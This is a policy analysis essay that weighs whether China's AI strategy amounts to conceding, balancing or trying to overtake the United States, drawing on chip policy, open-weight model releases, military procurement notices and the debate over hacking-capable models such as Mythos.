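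Qian objects to how both sides look for evidence. Many Chinese scientists think that general intelligence needs a body and experience of the physical world, so a Chinese attempt to build it might look like a robotics programme. Some laboratories also do what Americans would call early work on self-improving AI, but they do not use the term. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had found more than 100 new network designs in two days, and described the research in AI Plus terms. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code.

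Qian infers that official mentions of AGI are a poor measure of how hard China is trying to advance frontier AI. That is right, and it weakens the sceptics' argument based on the wording of plans. But it doesn't prove that there is a race, because companies have good business reasons to automate programming whether or not they believe in AGI. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian also advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. DeepSeek plainly takes it seriously, but there is much less evidence that the State Council does.

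Outsiders also see little of what the security services and armed forces do. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk noticed that an October 2025 guidance document from the Cyberspace Administration forbids officials to enter state secrets into AI models that are not cleared for them, which implies that some models are. Those models might only help civil servants with classified paperwork. A country that runs AI systems in secret could also train one in secret, but it would be hard to hide the chips and researchers needed for a frontier model.

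### How Mythos and Kimi K3 changed the debate

In the spring of 2026, many American observers thought their country was pulling further ahead in AI, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview strengthened that impression. Chinese developers then released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that even if American laboratories pull away again, China has shown it can close the gap quickly. According to an article in The Wire China, the two releases shocked people who had mistaken Beijing's focus on deployment for a lack of interest in the frontier.

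Kimi K3 refuted the claim that Chinese laboratories were not interested in frontier models. It is much weaker evidence of the government's aims, since the government had no known part in making it. Some commentators in July inferred what Beijing wanted from what Moonshot could do.

Mythos raised the question of whether a dangerous model would change the leaders' minds. *Kimi and Xi*, by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, observes that Chinese policy documents treat AI as a normal technology, like the internet, that a country should spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. That is why Xi can call for both openness and control in the same speech without seeing a contradiction. Schneider suspects this attitude could change within months if a Chinese model proved as good at hacking as Mythos, because the White House changed its own attitude in much the same way.

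ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes ways Beijing might respond to a model with strong hacking ability. It could let the developer release the model as usual, share it first with important organisations so they can fix their software, or take it over for government use and allow only a weakened version to be released. ChinaTalk's staff put the chance of a takeover at about 15%. One of them, Aqib Zakaria, doubts that officials would recognise such a model in time, because he does not believe regulators test for hacking ability. Zhang replies that regulators are probably in close contact with the laboratories, whatever the formal tests cover.

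By the summer, the debate had partly shifted from whether Chinese leaders believe in AGI to what they would do once a company gave them a very powerful model. A state could decide to use such a model even if it had never planned to race to build one.

### Which actions would reveal more

A statement is weak evidence when the speaker gains by making it and loses nothing if it proves false. Founders who talk about AGI attract investors and ambitious researchers. Zhang Peng of Z.ai, for instance, set out his theory of AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Xi's speeches to foreign audiences are weak evidence for similar reasons. Schneider compares Xi's Shanghai speech to his defence of open trade at Davos in 2017. Within weeks of the Davos speech, China put economic pressure on South Korea.

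Official plans are somewhat better evidence, because local governments spend money based on them. But the plans are so vague that anyone can cite them to support an existing project. Qian notes that state-backed laboratories already use AI Plus, a programme about applications, to justify research aimed at AGI. Liang's leaked remarks are useful evidence because he did not intend them for the public or for Washington, though he was still asking investors for money.

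Liang's actions support his words. He has put much of his own wealth into DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk. He secured his control of the company by leading its funding round in mid-2026, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. He also neglects products that could earn more and once considered closing the consumer chatbot that had made DeepSeek famous, which he would have little reason to do if he used AGI only as a slogan.

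Alibaba's actions are harder to interpret. In early 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years on data centres and other AI infrastructure, more than its entire capital spending in the previous decade. But those data centres also earn money from ordinary cloud customers. The share of its chips that Alibaba reserves for research with no early return would be better evidence about Wu's pursuit of superintelligence than its total spending.

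According to ChinaTalk's essay, a radical concentration of resources, together with a change of tone, would be the sign that China had begun to race. To concentrate chips in one or two laboratories, Beijing would have to take them from other companies and from provinces that want their own data centres. That would slow growth and anger officials, so Beijing would be unlikely to do it for show.

If a Chinese developer built a model as dangerous as Mythos, that could be a similar test of Xi's warning about loss of control. By blocking its release, China would lose some of the influence abroad that it has gained from open models. But officials might block it either because they feared it or because they wanted it for themselves. Fear would be the better explanation if they also kept it from their own security agencies until someone had shown that it was safe.

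## Which reading fits: concession, balancing or a bid to overtake

Few analysts of Chinese AI use the words concession or balancing, but most of their arguments support one reading or another, and many of the facts they rely on are the same. Analysts cite AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy, in support of all three readings, so by itself it does little to show which is right.

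### Has China settled for second place?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke come closest to reading China's response as concession. They argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". In their account, most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and see today's methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. They found no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project, but they did find strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks.

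Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a public event why the American lead in AI had not done more to destabilise relations with China. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, Krejsa reasoned, even a tenuous lead should seem "nearly intolerable" to him. *China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about putting AI to use soon than about AGI.

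Spending supports this view. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that investment by China's main cloud companies would stay flat in 2026, at under $40 billion. Four American companies had announced $650 billion by March, according to Brookings. Luong's list of Chinese companies omits ByteDance, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but including ByteDance would not come close to closing it.

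Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, however, say that China's leaders want AI mainly to move the economy away from cheap exports. They do not say that China feels beaten. On their account, China never entered a race to AGI, so it can hardly have conceded one, and its indifference to AGI does not mean it accepts American leadership in AI.

Researchers at CSET dispute the claim that China is indifferent to AGI. They were answering Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for applying AI while Americans fixated on AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but says the state also sponsors several routes to AGI. Besides large language models, these include systems modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and robots that learn from their surroundings. Some work on robots could therefore help both to spread AI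 and to develop AGI. This makes AI Plus weak evidence that China has given up on the frontier, though CSET's reply does not show how much money goes to AGI.

Beijing's policy on chip imports is even harder to reconcile with concession. Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip around the turn of 2026, and Beijing then limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers, as Kyle Chan reports for Brookings. A government content with second place would have let its developers buy the better product, but Beijing restricted their access for the sake of self-reliance. The decision also fits poorly with a rush to overtake the United States, since a government in that position would let its developers buy every chip available.

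### Offsetting American power

*WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026), a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats China's open models, low prices, infrastructure and partnerships across the developing world as one strategy. It describes this strategy as China's response to American efforts to preserve an advantage by controlling key technologies and working with allies.

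Low prices could seriously damage the American position. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warns that Chinese laboratories may turn America's best models into "expensive niche products". The American lead is worth less if few customers will pay for those models, and the lost revenue would leave American companies with less to spend on the next one.

Patrick Cronin is more concerned about China's partners. In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, he argues that Xi wants to export a complete AI system, from chips and cloud services to standards, training and rules. A country that adopted every layer would find it very hard to leave.

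The two governments also use similar methods, combining diffusion with control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of what happens when developers publish or withhold model weights, finds that Washington promotes American AI among its allies and restricts supplies to competitors. Beijing encourages open models abroad and regulates AI services at home, but those regulations give it no power to recall copies of models that foreigners have already downloaded.

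The balancing argument has a serious weakness, because some of the foreigners who use China's open models are American. Airbnb saves money by using Qwen, and the maker of Cursor built a product on a Moonshot model. Open weights may hurt OpenAI and Anthropic while making other American companies more productive. The export controls that Beijing drafted in October would do little to change this, since they would grant automatic licences for open releases.

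WAICO looks more like balancing, but its work so far does not. Graylin and colleagues describe two views of it. In the competitive view, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the complementary view, WAICO helps meet needs the UN has also identified. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second about the substance of the programme, which closely matches a fund the UN has proposed. Intentions alone do not meet Brooks and Wohlforth's tests, and nobody has shown that WAICO constrains American power or makes Beijing give up much.

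### What the Chinese military buys

Theories of balancing began with armies, so the military's use of these models bears directly on this reading. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchasing notices. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of AI-related notices from three years. The House committees that investigated Chinese models collected others, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes. These are some of the requests:

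| Date | Models | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Work on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for hacking, with "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, documents, analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
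| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Development work for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |

In other notices, buyers asked for DeepSeek to help coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. Of the notices that Reuters reviewed in 2025, a dozen named DeepSeek and only one named Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The notices from 2026 suggest that buyers have since become less attached to one developer.

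*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found only dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. Private companies had won most of the contracts for these tools, which is unusual. CSET found that 11 of the 15 largest winners of military AI contracts in general were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

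Chinese military specialists also disagree about how useful the models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology think DeepSeek could combine radar, satellite and drone data quickly enough to help commanders in electronic warfare. Specialists at an army academy object that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, such as choosing targets too aggressively. Others worry that open code will help an enemy find weaknesses. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption is still at an early stage.

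A purchasing notice shows what a unit wanted, not necessarily what it received or used. McFaul and Bresnick say that public notices are not enough to support comprehensive claims about military adoption, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* uses similar evidence to argue for keeping export controls on American chips, as McFaul and Bresnick do. The notices support the claim that the PLA benefits from Chinese models trained on American chips, but they cannot show how much it benefits.

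The PLA does not depend on Chinese models alone. According to Recorded Future (2025), a security company, the PLA's intelligence tools very likely use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The PLA would therefore have had useful models even if DeepSeek had published nothing.

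McFaul and Bresnick report that Chinese leaders hope AI will help the PLA narrow the gap with the American military or surpass it. This is internal balancing in the original sense of the term. It explains the PLA's conduct but not DeepSeek's or Alibaba's, since a military unit, like Airbnb, can download an open model without asking its developer.

Evidence of cooperation between a developer and the PLA would change this. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

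### A different route to first place

Those who think China wants to overtake the United States have to explain why it spends so much less on training. They usually answer that it is competing for something else. Chan calls China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots "a fundamentally different bet" on how AI will shape the future. Luong says Chinese policy rests on a theory that countries win leadership in AI through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" and do not need a single breakthrough model.

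The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, says Beijing treats AGI and wide adoption of AI as goals that reinforce each other. In its view, AGI is a means of modernising China and a "lever of international power". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) presents China's effort to write international rules as a new dimension of the 2017 national AI plan.

Chinese scientists' interest in robots makes this reading somewhat plausible. Qian points out that if general intelligence requires experience of the physical world, China's factories could become an advantage in reaching it, and its shortage of chips would matter less. But Qian suspects that the shortage helped make this theory attractive.

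The amount of computing used in Chinese training runs is evidence against a bid for the lead. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the Chinese model in Luong's comparison of large training runs from 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a thirty-third of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K3 has as many parameters as some American models, but this does not prove that its developer matched American spending on experiments and training.

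Jamestown's argument also relies heavily on AI Plus, whose targets concern use and not AGI.

If Ding is right about China's diffusion deficit, the country has also bet on something it does poorly. CSIS similarly finds that talk of a "different race" reflects a real difference between China and the United States but obscures how well each country can spread AI and how good its industrial policies are.

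Treating adoption as the contest also risks defining victory as whatever China happens to do well. Supporters of this view should say what would count as winning, such as faster productivity growth than in the United States or a larger share of worldwide AI revenue. By the measures available so far, China has more users than the United States but a lower rate of use, and its popular open models bring in little money.

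### Would it have happened anyway?

A fourth reading explains China's actions without a contest with the United States. On this view, companies publish models to win customers, ministries promote new industries as they always have, and observers in Washington mistake the result for a strategy. DigiChina notes that official ambitions in high technology go back decades. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) says that China's move to open source was "not the result of some grand strategy".

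Fortune, however, argues that American export controls forced Chinese companies to find cheaper designs and publish their models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) similarly argues that openness may have become attractive partly because of technological competition. A model that anyone can run and adapt locally becomes more valuable when developers cannot count on access to foreign systems.

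The chip controls gave Chinese developers another reason to publish their models, but "forced" is too strong, because publishing already made commercial sense. Meta published Llama without facing any such controls, and Alibaba has published more models than Chinese companies that have far less compute.

If companies release open models for business reasons, they should restrict them when openness hurts the business. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that this has begun, with Moonshot now requiring cloud companies that offer its open models to sign separate commercial agreements. Caixin argues that investors will not keep paying for models that rivals can use for free, and expects developers to raise more barriers. The benefits of an open ecosystem would then shrink, whatever officials wanted. This prediction helps separate the companies' motives from the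 state's, because commerce would no longer explain open release if the government paid developers to stay open while their investors wanted them to close.

The fourth reading does not explain everything. No company gained from the order that stopped Meta's purchase of Manus, and the draft export controls create work for developers who had opposed tighter rules. A government that cared only about growth would have had less reason to limit H200 imports, unless it expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up soon.

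### Which came first?

Dates can rule out some explanations. A measure from 2017 cannot be a response to GPT-4, and a long text published three days after an American announcement was probably not written in response to it.

| Chinese measure | Preceding American event | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: state funds for chips | None relevant here | Older industrial policy |
| 2017: national AI plan, including open-source platforms | None relevant here | Older policy, though China was already behind |
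| 2018: Xi calls for core technologies made at home | Penalties on the telecoms company ZTE, weeks earlier | A response to American pressure |
| October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative | Tighter chip controls, one day earlier | Too soon to be a reply, but perhaps an answer to the first controls of 2022 |
| January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 | OpenAI releases o1, months earlier | A response to an American product |
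| July 2025: Li Qiang proposes what became WAICO | American AI plan, three days earlier | Almost certainly in preparation before |
| Early 2026: investigation of the Manus sale | Meta announces the purchase, days earlier | A response to an American company |
| Early 2026: limits on H200 imports | Washington allows sales of the chip | A response, but to looser controls |
| Summer 2026: talks on limiting access to Chinese models | Mythos in April, ban on foreign users in June | Probably a response in part |

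Much of the basic policy predates the American lead of 2023. Luong traces official support for open source through the 2017 plan and the 2021 five-year plan. Alibaba and Baidu saw without instructions from the State Council that Google and Meta had gained from publishing software.

This is weaker support for the fourth reading than it seems, because a policy that predates GPT-4 can still be a response to being behind. The first target in the 2017 plan was to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2020, a goal that a country already in the lead would not need to set.

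In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Loke dates the turn towards self-reliance to 2018. Weeks after the United States imposed penalties on ZTE, Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". In this account, Chinese leaders were reacting to American power over their supplies, which they would have had reason to fear even if their own AI models had been the best.

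The responses with the clearest dates had narrow aims. DeepSeek wanted to reproduce what o1 could do, and officials wanted to stop a particular sale. For the broad programmes, the dates are consistent with several motives. AI Plus came seven months after R1, but the premier had announced it ten months before R1, so DeepSeek's success could explain the government's enthusiasm for the programme in 2025 but not the original idea.

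### How the conduct compares with the predictions

Each reading implies different conduct. In the table, "neutral" means the conduct would be about as likely whether or not the reading were true.

| Conduct | Concession | Balancing | Bid to overtake | Business and older policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building models | Against | Fits | Mostly against | Fits | Developers chase the best American models with much smaller training runs |
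| Publishing weights | Neutral | Partly fits | Mostly against | Fits | Companies gain customers and fame; the state allows it |
| Limiting chip imports | Against | Fits | Against | Partly fits | Beijing put self-reliance ahead of faster progress |
| Controlling exports | Against | Partly fits | Neutral | Partly fits | The state guards know-how but would license open releases |
| AI Plus | Partly fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Its targets concern use, not rank |
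| WAICO | Against | Partly fits | Partly fits | Neutral | It gathers partners but has announced no budget or binding duties |
| Talks with Washington | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | China accepted no limit that the United States did not |
| Military use of models | Against | Fits | Neutral | Partly fits | The PLA wants to narrow the gap with American forces |
| Stated aims | Against | Neutral | Partly fits | Fits | Some founders pursue AGI; official plans stress applications |

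Concession is the weakest of the three readings. Its supporters are right that China emphasizes applications, but hardly anything else in China's conduct suggests that it accepts a subordinate role. The talks might have been an exception if China had offered more than it received.

Balancing scores well partly because its criteria are so easy to meet. Any ambitious government tries to build strong industries, rely less on other countries and strengthen ties abroad, so counting matching cells would favor the vaguest reading. The most informative rows are those in which someone accepted a disadvantage or passed up an opportunity, especially the row on limits on chip imports. A country that had conceded would have bought the chips, and so would a country willing to do anything to reach AGI first.

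A rival explanation for the import limits is that they protect Chinese chipmakers, but this overlaps with balancing. One reason Chinese leaders have wanted their own chip industry since 2018 is that Washington can cut them off from foreign chips. Industrial policy has thus become a form of internal balancing, and it may be impossible to separate the two.

Internal balancing is therefore the best description of the Chinese state's response, provided the term means reducing dependence on the United States rather than matching every American model. The evidence for external balancing is weaker and comes mostly from 2026. China may still be trying to overtake the United States, but supporting that reading would take evidence of either much larger training runs or wide use of AI producing the advantage its defenders expect.

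### Companies and officials

Most of the disagreement among analysts shrinks once they specify whether they mean the conduct of the state or of companies. The House chairmen interpret Moonshot's low prices as state strategy, while Fortune interprets them as firms adapting to a shortage. Both may be partly right, because officials can exploit what a company does for its own reasons.

Still, the interests of Chinese AI developers and the government diverge in observable ways. Developers want more Nvidia chips, while the government wants them to use Chinese ones. Startups with foreign customers often avoid state investors.

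In July 2026 Graylin noticed that lab heads reported no pressure to close their models, while the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on access. Graylin offered three explanations: the companies had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft supports the third but does not rule out disagreement among officials.

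The state also has power over the companies, since it can stop a sale or buy their shares. Officials have let developers publish powerful open models despite obvious drawbacks, so those releases partly reflect Beijing's choices, whereas the size of Kimi K3 mainly reflects Moonshot's.

More than one reading may be right at once, because Chinese companies and the government may be pursuing different aims without a common plan. DeepSeek's founder may be trying to reach AGI, Alibaba may be trying to sell cloud services, and the State Council may be trying to make the economy less vulnerable.

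### Has the answer changed since 2023?

When the United States introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, some experts estimated that it led China by three years or more. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, describes how these estimates fell to months after DeepSeek released R1 and, briefly, to weeks in July 2026. By most careful measures the gap was still longer than weeks, but China had narrowed it.

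In 2023 Chinese developers were building on Meta's models, and the government mainly asked other countries not to exclude China. It was reasonable to read this as reluctant acceptance of second place, although the 2017 goal remained in force. By 2026 the state had models to offer its partners and technology it thought worth guarding. External balancing requires something that attracts partners, and China had much less to offer before R1.

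Loke sees Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai as the culmination of a long development rather than a sudden change of direction. In this interpretation, China wants to take part in AI, be "a leader" in it and share its benefits. China's aims of self-reliance and wide use have changed less than its means of pursuing them.

If China wanted only a tolerable gap, its effort should have slackened after Kimi K3. Instead, Moonshot released a stronger version within months, and DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October. This evidence is inconclusive because the gap was small only briefly and on only some measures. Both examples also concern companies, which would keep competing with one another even if the government were satisfied.

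A second test may have come sooner than most observers expected. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The American standards agency NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. However, the developer is a competitor of Z.ai, and NIST's ranking covers only open-weight models.

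If the comparison with Mythos is right, a Chinese company has already released a model with hacking abilities that Anthropic kept from the public in April, and Beijing did not prevent it. That is hard to explain as balancing, because American agencies and criminals who attack Chinese networks can also use the weights. Officials may simply have failed to recognise what the model could do. The October draft would require a licence for the next such release, and whether officials ever refuse one would be better evidence of their priorities than this release.
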